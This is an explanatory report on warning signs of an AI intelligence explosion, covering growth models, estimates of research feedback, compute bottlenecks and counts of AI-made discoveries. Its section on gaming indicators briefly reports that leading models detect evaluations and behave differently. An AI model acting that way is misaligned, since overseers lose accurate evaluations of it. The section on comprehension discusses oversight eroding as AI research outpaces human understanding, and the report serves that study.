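# Early warning indicators of an AI intelligence explosion

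## What an intelligence explosion is and what a warning sign must show

An intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining process in which better AI produces still better AI at a rising rate. The mathematician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965, and for decades most of the discussion took place outside universities, on internet forums and in popular books. It has since become a practical matter because AI companies use their own systems to do part of their research. According to Scribner's *What "RSI" means* (2026), Anthropic reported in September 2026 that AI led about 26% of its research and development work and collaborated on 90%. Figures like these are compatible both with an explosion that is already under way and with one that never comes. An early warning indicator is a measurement or observation that helps distinguish such cases while there is still time to act.

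### Good's argument

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine would design better machines than people can. Those machines would be even better designers, and so on, until human intelligence had fallen far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that many quotations leave out.

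Three years earlier, Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had sketched the process in more practical terms. Engineers would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, then educate it, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor. He expected this to start an "explosive" development in science, far faster than any before. He guessed that this would happen in 1978, and his 1965 forecast was for some time before 2000. Both dates passed without an ultraintelligent machine, which counts against his timing but does not refute his reasoning.

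In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) rewrote that logic as a chain of premises, so that critics could see which ones they might reject. In his argument, people build human-level AI, and then they or their machines extend it to AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI+ then leads to AI++, which is at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The explosion occurs in the step from AI+ to AI++, which depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis would fail if, for example, a 10% gain in one generation yielded only a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. Each machine would still be more intelligent than its maker, but intelligence would level off about 21% above its starting point.

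This is why Good's word "unquestionably" was too strong. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that ideas may become harder to find, and that the process may stall for lack of something other than intelligence, such as computing power or data. They roughly calculated in September 2026 that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself but appeared to be strengthening.

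Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors, is the mechanism behind an intelligence explosion. In the strict sense, they do this without needing humans. Cunningham and colleagues credit the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising the term and list several competing definitions. The broadest requires only that a technology contribute to its own improvement, which is true of almost any technology in history, while others require full automation. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, prefers to treat self-improvement as a property of the whole research system, including people and computers, so a laboratory full of people can already be part of a runaway process.

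### Automation, acceleration and explosion

Writers often conflate three conditions that can occur separately. AI research automation is the share of the work of building AI that AI systems do. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide that work into proposing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results, and AI can take over any part of it. AI research acceleration is how much faster AI capabilities improve than in a stated earlier period. In an intelligence explosion, faster progress causes further acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues test for this by asking whether progress would still get faster if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power were held fixed. They call such a process a self-sustaining acceleration, and reserve "intelligence explosion" for the mathematical extreme in which capabilities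 go to infinity in finite time. No physical process can do that, so in practice a warning sign must point to self-sustaining acceleration.

Automation can rise steeply while the pace of progress stays the same. A laboratory's AI systems might take over half the research, so that staff and systems together do twice as much work as the staff did alone. If each further improvement now takes twice as much work to find, the laboratory advances exactly as fast as before. Similarly, steady progress in older industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, has needed ever more research effort. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes that more automation may simply be the next step needed to keep AI progress at its current pace.

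Even when automation makes AI researchers more productive, AI progress speeds up by much less. Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as time to have them. If the two matter about equally, making researchers four times as productive only doubles the rate at which they find better methods. Better methods are also only one source of capability gains, because companies train on more computing power each year. Cotra estimates that doubling the overall pace of AI progress takes a researcher uplift (how many times more research work a person gets done with AI than without it) of roughly four to nine. A company can therefore accurately report both large gains in staff productivity and modest acceleration.

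AI progress can also accelerate without an explosion. A company that triples its spending on chips will probably improve its models faster, but only for as long as the spending keeps growing. Something similar may have happened with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. The early 2026 forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It linked the faster growth to a shift of computing power into reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and predicted that growth would slow once that shift was complete. If that explanation is right, the acceleration was real, but its cause could not continue indefinitely.

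AI can also cause a speed-up that fades. Progress jumps when AI first takes over a body of research, but if the feedback is weak, progress then slows as the easy improvements run out. In November 2026, researchers at the evaluation organisation METR concluded that capability progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace over a year. That is acceleration, but it doesn't establish whether the faster pace can maintain and increase itself.

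An intelligence explosion can be hard to detect early because it can start without visible acceleration. Burtsev compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder, and expresses the result as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. When the number is above one, each gain leads to a larger gain in the next round of development. But a system only slightly above one amplifies so slowly that its progress looks ordinary, while a well-funded system below one may be improving very fast. Burtsev concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of an explosion, and that diagnosing one requires estimates of feedback and difficulty across successive generations of models.

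Waiting for complete automation would also be a mistake, because AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report partly because its argument did not account for this possibility.

### The three feedback loops

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three loops through which AI can improve AI. In the software loop, AI finds better training algorithms, data and ways of using a finished model. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips and chip factories. Forethought's researchers describe their estimates for each loop, given below, as very rough. Room for improvement is measured in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better methods.

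| Loop | Main delay in each cycle | Chance that the loop alone would accelerate | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new leading model | About 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Many months to fit new designs into factories and print a stock of chips | About 65% | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | About 80% | About a hundred-thousandfold, using energy captured on Earth |

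These probabilities leave out human obstacles such as regulation or conflict. Forethought expects the loops to start in the order the table lists them and to add to one another, so a software loop too weak to cause an explosion by itself could still contribute to a later one that also draws on chips.

The software cycle could run fastest because no step has to wait for a factory. Adjustments after the main training run take less than the three months, and AI may shorten the training too. Software is also the easiest of the three to automate because the work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can generate the data they need and have direct access to their own workflows. Much chip expertise, by contrast, passes from master to apprentice inside other firms.

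The same features make the software loop hard for outsiders to see. A new chip factory needs land, machinery and suppliers, and takes years to build in plain sight. A better training method may exist only as code on a company's servers, and outsiders may learn of it only when the company releases a model that uses it, or never. The loop most likely to sustain itself, by Forethought's numbers, is also the slowest and most visible, while the loop that could surprise people leaves the fewest traces outside the company.

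### What makes an indicator useful

A good indicator of an intelligence explosion is what economists call a leading indicator, one that moves before the event of interest. Economic growth would be a lagging indicator, moving only afterwards, because new AI systems take time to spread through the economy. Even a measure that responds faster can be published too late. If a company trains a new frontier model every three months, an annual statistic can be four model generations out of date. Chan and colleagues treat tests of AI on research tasks as a leading indicator because they measure what AI could do before companies have reorganised their work around it. However, these tests are less realistic, since they mostly cover software engineering, and actual research has vaguer goals and messier feedback.

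A warning sign should also rarely give false alarms. This is hard to check because there is no record of past intelligence explosions to test it against, as seismologists have for earthquakes. The case for any indicator therefore has to rest on an explanation of why it would change in an explosion and not otherwise. Total capability growth is a weak indicator by this standard, since extra spending on chips also increases it.

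Indicators can also be gamed. Test questions leak into training data, companies can train on the tests, and leading models increasingly detect when they are being evaluated and behave differently. Companies may also choose what to publish, and their incentives are mixed. A high figure for AI's contribution to research is good advertising, but, as Chan and colleagues observe, it may also stir public fear of unemployment or of an uncontrollable explosion.

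Finally, someone outside the company has to be able to see the indicator, or at least check it. Most of the promising candidates fail this test. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists internal productivity figures, logs of code changes and analyses of the research process as the most informative data on AI's role in AI research, and the companies hold all of it. Giving outsiders access does not fully solve the problem. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the assessors were free to publish their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Complete openness at one company would not be enough either if Burtsev is right that improvements passing between laboratories can make a whole industry self-amplifying when no single laboratory is.

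No known measure does well on all four criteria. Chan and colleagues propose fourteen measures and recommend interpreting them together. For example, growing use of AI in high-stakes research decisions might be harmless, but it would be much more worrying if defects in AI-produced work were rising at the same time.

### Pace and comprehension

Most candidate indicators belong to one of two families. One family measures the pace of progress, using metrics such as time horizons, the computing power needed to reach a fixed score, or a capabilities index (a single score for a model, estimated statistically from its results on many benchmarks). These metrics stay close to the definition of an explosion, but they record a speed-up without identifying its cause, and they need several generations of models to establish a trend.

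The other family of signs would show that AI output is growing faster than people can understand it. Good expected this too. In the abstract of his 1965 paper, he wrote that machines would design all the later machines and asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Chan and colleagues give more everyday reasons. Automated research may rely on unfamiliar mathematics and may produce more than people have time to read, and researchers who do less hands-on work may lose detailed knowledge of their own systems.

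Any such warning sign depends on the difference between verification and comprehension. Verification establishes that a result is correct. Comprehension is a person's ability to explain why it is correct, and to use and extend it. Good's 1962 essay describes a result that people could both verify and comprehend. An early program proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal by comparing the triangle with its mirror image. The two match side for side, so their angles match as well. The programmers might not have thought of this proof, but anyone can follow it. If a computer has checked every step of a million-step proof, however, mathematicians can be certain that the theorem is true and still have no idea why. Similarly, an AI company can verify a new training method by running it and watching the scores rise. Comprehending the method means being able to explain why they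 rose and when the method would fail.

The gap may widen because of how companies train their models. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) attributes many recent gains, particularly in coding and mathematics, to training on problems whose answers can be checked automatically. This training rewards correct answers but doesn't particularly reward understandable ones, so verified results can accumulate faster than people can understand them. Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. By that definition, a company that can verify results but not understand them has lost part of its oversight, even if every result is correct.

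Experts' failure to understand AI work is a poor warning sign by itself, though. In 1962 Good proposed saying that a machine had made a "judgement" when its designers did not fully understand the logic of its decision, and he expected this even from simple learning machines. It would be more informative if experts who could follow AI work last year, in the areas that matter for building AI, could no longer follow it this year.

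The choice of area matters because Chalmers distinguishes a capacity that amplifies itself, such as skill at programming AI systems, from other capacities that rise only if they are correlated with it. A burst of AI discoveries in mathematics is direct evidence about mathematics, but it is evidence about an intelligence explosion only to the extent that the same ability helps AI to improve AI. Salvaggio doubts that it does, because choosing which questions to pursue and recognising a failed approach are much harder to grade automatically than a proof.

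## What growth models say to look for

Economists have long studied technologies that get harder to improve as they get better. In 1995 Charles Jones proposed a model of this that became standard, and researchers now apply it to AI. The model gives an exact condition under which AI progress would keep accelerating on its own. In the model, progress can look almost the same for years whether or not AI meets that condition.

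### The growth equation

In the version used for AI, software improves at the rate

dA/dt = k · E^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of software, or how much capability a developer gets from a fixed amount of computing power, and dA/dt is how fast that level rises. E is research effort, by people or AI systems.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how the rate of discovery grows with research effort. If λ were 1, twice the effort would produce discoveries twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, it produces them only about 1.5 times as fast, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each time software doubles, the same effort yields a percentage improvement about 29% smaller.

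The constant k covers everything else that makes research productive. A higher k speeds up progress without changing whether the progress feeds on itself. Burtsev finds the same in his own model.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. Replacing E with A in the equation, and dividing by A to get a percentage growth rate, gives

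(dA/dt) / A ∝ A^(λ−β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as software improves. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r, so progress accelerates only if r exceeds 1. When research effort grows steadily, r is also the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort, which means that researchers can try to estimate it before AI has automated anything.

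### Two futures that start alike

Suppose the first doubling of software under full automation takes 12 months, and β is 0.5. Each later doubling then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before it.

| Doubling | λ = 0.6 (r = 1.2) | λ = 0.4 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 11.2 months | 12.9 months |
| Third | 10.4 months | 13.8 months |
| Sixth | 8.5 months | 17.0 months |
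| Eleventh | 6 months | 24 months |

The left column shows an intelligence explosion and the right column shows a slowdown, yet after two years software would be at about 4.2 times its starting level in the first case and 3.8 times in the second. Existing measurements are far too rough to distinguish the two. For example, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that training efficiency for language models doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

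The ratio of λ to β determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference between them determines how quickly. With r still at 1.2 but λ at 1, the second doubling would take 10.7 months. Forethought in effect sets λ to 1 in its examples and starts from a much faster pace. It guesses that full automation would add so many AI researchers that software's doubling time would fall from about six months to one or two. This jump would happen whatever the value of r.

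If the first doubling then took a month and r were 3, the next four would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If r were 0.7, they would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Even with r at 0.7, software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Forethought compares that, very roughly, with the current yearly growth in the capacity of leading AI systems from software, chips and spending combined. A burst of very fast progress after automation is therefore weak evidence that r exceeds 1.

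### Estimates of r

Forethought collected estimates from several fields by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew.

| Field | Estimate of r | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (5th to 95th percentile: 0.8 to 2.4) | Training efficiency and number of researchers, 2012–2022 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | Epoch AI's central estimate |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Epoch AI's central estimate, for efficiency in using training data |
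| Programs that solve logic problems (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 | Epoch AI's central estimate |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Epoch AI's central estimate |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 | Median efficiency growth of 28% a year, against roughly 7% a year for US programming jobs and computer science degrees |

Preliminary work at Epoch AI suggested that r for language models was at least as high as for image recognition. Forethought then adjusted for gains these figures leave out. Better prompting and fine-tuning multiply the gains from better training, which might raise r by up to a factor of two, and new capabilities might double it again. Forethought's best guess for r became 1 to 4. But the historical improvements all happened while researchers were getting more computing power every year, so Forethought cut its guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware.

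That range includes both a clear fizzle and a clear explosion, and the adjustments that produced it rest more on judgement than on measurement. The image recognition figure also concerns the compute needed to train a system, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to run each one. r cannot stay high forever, because further research yields nothing once a given stock of chips is doing as much as is physically possible. An explosion could therefore begin and then stop when r falls below 1.

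Cunningham and colleagues use a different method and estimate that r is about 1, which is the boundary. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, and they count computing power for experiments as part of the effort. Other estimates they list put algorithmic progress as high as tenfold a year, which would raise r to about 2 if effort still tripled each year. But effort may also be growing faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, and counting that growth would lower r.

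### METR's model of the feedback loop

The fully automated case doesn't describe the present, when people and AI systems do research together. Cunningham (METR) and colleagues model the loop as a chain of elasticities, each the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The loop sustains itself if the product of three elasticities is greater than 1: the returns to research, the response of research effort to AI capability, and the response of capability to better algorithms.

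They set the returns to research at 1 and measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points. With these values, the condition holds if each additional index point makes research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 are one point apart, so the condition would hold if switching from the first to the second gave Anthropic 15% more research for the same inputs.

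To see whether it does, they used the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies had found no conclusive benefit from AI. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated, which would make the true average even lower. But AI became much more useful over the period it covers, so the latest points may be worth more than the earlier ones. The threshold is no more certain. It would fall to about 8% if r were 2, and the same 9% would then be enough.

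Two of the authors, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, described the calibration as "very loose" in a note published by METR (2026). They consider the link from AI capability to the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain part. Surveys of researcher uplift and an estimate from code output by METR researcher Thomas Kwa provide some evidence about this link, but neither directly measures how much research a more capable model adds.

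### Computing power as a bottleneck

The growth equation reinforces Cotra's point about experiments. If labour and computing power contribute equally to research effort, making researchers ten times as productive multiplies that effort by only about 3.2 (the square root of ten). If λ is 0.6, algorithmic progress then becomes only about twice as fast. Linch (2026) compares this to the Manhattan Project in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, arguing that physicists who thought twice as fast would not have built the bomb in half the time.

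This arithmetic assumes that labour and computing power can partly replace each other. If they replace each other easily, millions of AI researchers could make up for a shortage of experiments by reasoning, but if every promising idea needs its own large experiment, the researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily one replaces the other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, but two versions of their model gave conflicting results. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs took the rest.

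Forethought gives several reasons why fixed hardware might not stop the loop. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Small experiments can also stand in for large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers with time to spare could check every design for bugs, stop failed runs early and favour methods that need little computing, such as better prompting.

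The opposing evidence is that some of the best methods work well only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic progress in the main phase of training was about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. If this pattern is inherent to the algorithms, improvements will stop when computing power stops growing. But the pattern may exist only because researchers expected more chips every year and had little reason to look for methods that did not need them.

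Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, shows that capabilities cannot head towards infinity at a finite date unless the time for one trip around the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential without meeting that condition. Ord thinks other modellers have neglected this important case. Training a leading model takes months, so meeting the condition would require each generation to train faster than the last. Developers could do this by giving up some capability. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could cut training time to a third and use the remaining tenfold gain to build a stronger model.

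A loop can also stall because AI helps with only part of the work. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by almost half and then stops falling. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and expect larger gains where results are easy to check, as in running models more efficiently, than in the design of new architectures. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. It can strip the low branches quickly, but its speed there is weak evidence of how it will do higher up.

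### Naam's objections and the replies

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, though he adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same. He charts the loop's strength with the model of Cunningham and colleagues, whose numbers, 9% against 15%, imply a shortfall of less than a factor of two. If their other values are right, a gap as large as Naam's would mean that those 16 index points had made researchers only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, rather than four times. METR's survey of technical workers, who reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, is closer to the lower range. The disagreement may therefore depend largely on how far to trust self-reports from staff at one company.

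*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises four arguments for the estimate: AI can automate only short stretches of research, each gain in capability yields a smaller speed-up than the one before, faster progress takes exponentially more chips and money, and progress shows no sign of accelerating.

The last of these has held up worst. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the doubling in pace it found at Anthropic in November. That is a serious problem for the claim that nothing has changed, but a much smaller one for the claim that the loop cannot sustain itself, because a growth spurt would also produce a single doubling.

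Diminishing returns to research do not by themselves rule out an explosion. Smith also describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress takes more research spending than the last. They conclude that ideas are probably getting harder to find. This means that β in the growth equation is above zero, which almost everyone accepts, but ruling out an explosion requires β to be larger than λ. Forethought gives a toy example in which each doubling of software takes 50% more work than the previous one, yet progress still accelerates because each doubling also doubles the AI workforce. The need for more chips, discussed above, is a stronger objection, but it depends on the same unresolved question of whether labour can replace experiments.

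The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the short stretches of research to lengthen quickly. In an essay that Smith quotes, he argues that AI research resembles mathematics in that its results can be checked, so AI can practise on it thousands of times. In fields like that, he says, AI has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, concedes to sceptics that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive at ordinary jobs.

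The crux is whether AI can learn to choose good research directions, not just carry them out. Salvaggio doubts it, but there is some evidence that it can. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. However, these were decisions about the next step, which are still far from decisions about what to work on for a year.

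The METR note sides with neither camp. It lists most of the same obstacles as the sceptics, but finds overwhelming evidence for none of them and says that an extended and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out.

### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus made an earlier attempt to derive warning signs from a growth model in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, which he circulated in 2015 and published in 2021. He defined a singularity as a point after which improvements in computing make the whole economy grow faster and faster. The outcome in his model depends on how easily information technology can replace other things. If it replaces them easily, the fastest-improving part of the economy comes to dominate the rest; otherwise, slow-moving sectors hold back growth however cheap computing becomes.

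Nordhaus used economic data, mainly from the United States, to test several predictions about what should happen before a singularity. Consumers should spend a growing share of their money on information goods. The owners of capital should receive a rising share of national income, computers and software should make up more of that capital, and productivity and wages should grow at an increasing rate. He found that capital's share of income was rising, as was the share of information technology within capital, but productivity growth was not accelerating. Most of the tests failed, and he concluded that a singularity was not near.

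Unlike most discussions of an intelligence explosion, Nordhaus stated in advance what the data should look like if the theory were true. But his tests would probably detect an explosion too late to give early warning. The loop that Cunningham and colleagues describe needs only "narrow" capabilities, the ones useful for improving algorithms. These could accelerate inside an AI company while the wider economy hardly changed. In a 2026 survey they cite, nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years, even though AI improved enormously in that time. Tests for an intelligence explosion therefore have to measure AI research directly.

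### Separating a one-time speed-up from an explosion

If r is below 1, the speed-up from automation fades once there is little research left to automate. Linch suggests that this year's twofold speed-up could soon become fourfold and then eightfold. The growth equation supports that extrapolation only if r is above 1, or if companies keep automating more of the work or adding more chips.

| What to measure | One-time speed-up | Explosion |
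|---|---|---|
| Time for each doubling of software, at constant staff and computing power | Lengthens once automation stops spreading | Keeps getting shorter |
| Research effort for each doubling, including work by AI | More than twice as much as for the previous doubling | Less than twice as much |
| Extra research productivity from each capabilities-index point | Stays below the threshold, or falls back below it | Stays above the threshold (about 15% if r is 1) |
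| Where AI produces its gains | Mostly where results are cheap to check | In the slow parts of development too |
| Time between model generations | Stays tied to long training runs | Shrinks |

AI companies won't hold their staff and chips constant for a measurement, so analysts have to estimate how much of any speed-up came from adding them. Even then, the result for the first row could take years to become clear if r is close to 1. Growth in computing power is also not always separate from the loop, because better models bring in revenue that companies can spend on chips. This could sustain an acceleration even if software alone could not.

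The second and third rows need figures that companies rarely publish. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much of their research budgets AI companies spend on running AI systems. The best way to learn how far labour can replace computing power would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of each, but this is expensive. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour and keep the human teams unchanged. The cheapest option would be for a company to ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

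## Counting discoveries in mathematics, algorithms and security

AI companies rarely publish how their research spending turns into progress, but they publish many of the discoveries their models make, which anyone can count. In mathematics and computer security, the counts rose steeply in 2026. The rise could be a sign of an intelligence explosion only if it came from better AI and not just from more searching.

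### Open problems in mathematics

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 fell in the six months before December 2026, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four. The wave included the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's internal Claude models.

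That pace is sixteen times the old record. It is also far above an older baseline from AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, which tracked conjectures listed on Wikipedia and found that about half were resolved within 100 years. At that rate, 100 open problems would yield about 0.7 solutions a year. AI Impacts warns that its data probably contain several biases, but the figure is consistent with djbinder's count for 1992 to 2025, which averages less than one a year.

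A ranking by fame could exaggerate the jump. Companies want publicity, so they may aim their models at famous problems. Problems solved decades ago have also had less time to collect mentions as open problems, which could make the past look slower than it was. But these biases would have to be enormous to produce a sixteenfold difference, and a ranking made differently gives a similar result. For ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), language models compared pairs of problems by importance, with fame as only one of several criteria. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that a single OpenAI release in October contained results on 90 of those 500 problems.

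A minority of the results in this wave are counterexamples, which are less impressive because a computer can sometimes find one just by trying many cases. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues put the share in OpenAI's release at 21%.

In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush collected all the public data they could find for METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) and looked for changes in slope around the start of the year. They found that AI had helped to solve three problems from five well-known lists, including the Jacobian conjecture, a question about when equations built from polynomials can be reversed. They considered this weak evidence of acceleration. On one of the lists, by the mathematician Ben Green, just under two problems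 a year had been solved since 2019, and then three more were solved in 2026, two of them by AI. On another list, of 78 problems in computational geometry, AI had solved none and the pace of solutions was slowing.

Longer lists gave METR more data but less reliable dates. The number of solutions to the hundreds of problems that Paul Erdős left behind rose in 2026, but it had also risen in 2024, for reasons METR could not explain. The website that tracks these problems records when its editor learned of a solution, which may be decades after someone found it.

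Counting papers doesn't solve this problem. Monthly combinatorics submissions to the preprint server arXiv roughly doubled, from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. However, *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026), which studied papers across many fields up to June, found no increase in the number of theorems, figures or tables per paper.

Less than eight weeks after METR's review, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. The company reported solving 63% of the problems in full and special cases of another 27%. By Leech and colleagues' count, 42% came with fully computer-checked proofs, and OpenAI had withdrawn three others within days. One paper proved that a large region contains no zeros of the Riemann zeta function, a first step towards the full Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge proved the following month. METR's caution about mathematics was reasonable in August,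 but the evidence for acceleration is now overwhelming.

### More attempts or easier targets

More attempts produce more discoveries even if AI gets no better. In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten long-standing problems and reported spending less than $2,000 on each. As the software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out, the company did not reveal how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

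OpenAI was more open in October, disclosing that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, which means it fully solved about 6% of them. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. If failed attempts cost about the same, the whole run cost $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 for each full solution. These figures exclude the cost of training the model, and OpenAI spent more on the zeta function result. Even so, universities spend far more than this on mathematicians every year and had never produced anything like these results, so a surge in spending on attempts cannot be the main explanation.

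Before the autumn, it was more plausible that AI was succeeding in mathematics because its targets were easier. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reported in August that AI's greatest mathematical successes had come on Erdős's problems, which are unusual enough that mathematicians were studying what set them apart. The later results cover most broad areas of mathematics and some of its hardest questions.

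A model solves the problems that are easiest for it first, and it would probably do worse on the 3,600 or so that it failed to solve in October. Willison quotes a passage that describes good open problems as being mined "in a non-renewable fashion". The number of solutions could therefore fall next year even if AI keeps improving, or jump again when a stronger model arrives. Neither change would be strong evidence about whether AI was speeding up its own progress.

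Giving each new model the same problems and the same budget would be more informative. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a fixed list of open problems that could be used for such a test, because a computer program can check any proposed solution. In August, a writer for the newsletter Understanding AI reported that AI had solved three of the 50 problems, most of them among the less interesting.

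### Security flaws

METR found that discoveries accelerated most in computer security. The table compares the number of vulnerabilities that four software projects or companies disclosed in 2025 with the number they disclosed in part of 2026. The fourth column assumes that the 2026 pace continues for the whole year.

| Software | 2025 | 2026 so far | Pace relative to 2025 | Openly credited to AI in 2026 |
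|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | About 11 times | 18, and perhaps 9 more |
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | About 8 times | 15 |
| Firefox (web browser) | 210 | 342 by 4 August | About 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | About 2.5 times | 26 |

AI gets credit for finding many of the new flaws in the two small projects but very few of those at Microsoft, perhaps because people do not always disclose that they used AI. Microsoft told customers in July to expect more security updates as AI helped defenders find more problems. Some of the rise in discoveries could also come from people searching harder by traditional means because they fear what AI will find. Funding also matters, and Anthropic alone pledged up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing vulnerabilities with its Mythos Preview model.

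The rise looks smaller when the flaws are weighted by importance. METR generally found less acceleration among severe vulnerabilities, and cURL's developers rated 12 of the 15 AI-credited flaws as low severity. The security company VulnCheck found that the number of newly disclosed vulnerabilities grew 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to have exploited grew only 10%.

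Exploitation often comes months or years after disclosure, so the gap between flaws found and flaws exploited may close. In *The Vulnpocalypse*, Venables (2026) wrote in late October that many organisations with old, unfixed weaknesses had escaped only because attackers lacked the resources to reach them all, and that this might not last. For detecting an intelligence explosion, the number of flaws found is the better measure of what AI can do, because the number exploited mostly reflects what attackers choose to do with it.

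### Algorithms

Faster algorithms are closer to the work of building AI, and here METR found no clear acceleration in August.

| Series | What it measures | Trend by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT speedrun | Time to train a small language model | Regular records since September 2025, unclear whether faster than before |
| CIFAR-10 speedrun | Time to train an image classifier | An AI system cut the record by about 23%, not unusual by past standards |
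| Hutter Prize | Compression of a fixed body of Wikipedia text | No new record since October 2023 |
| Gurobi | Speed of a commercial program for planning and scheduling problems | Gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% in its last four yearly releases |
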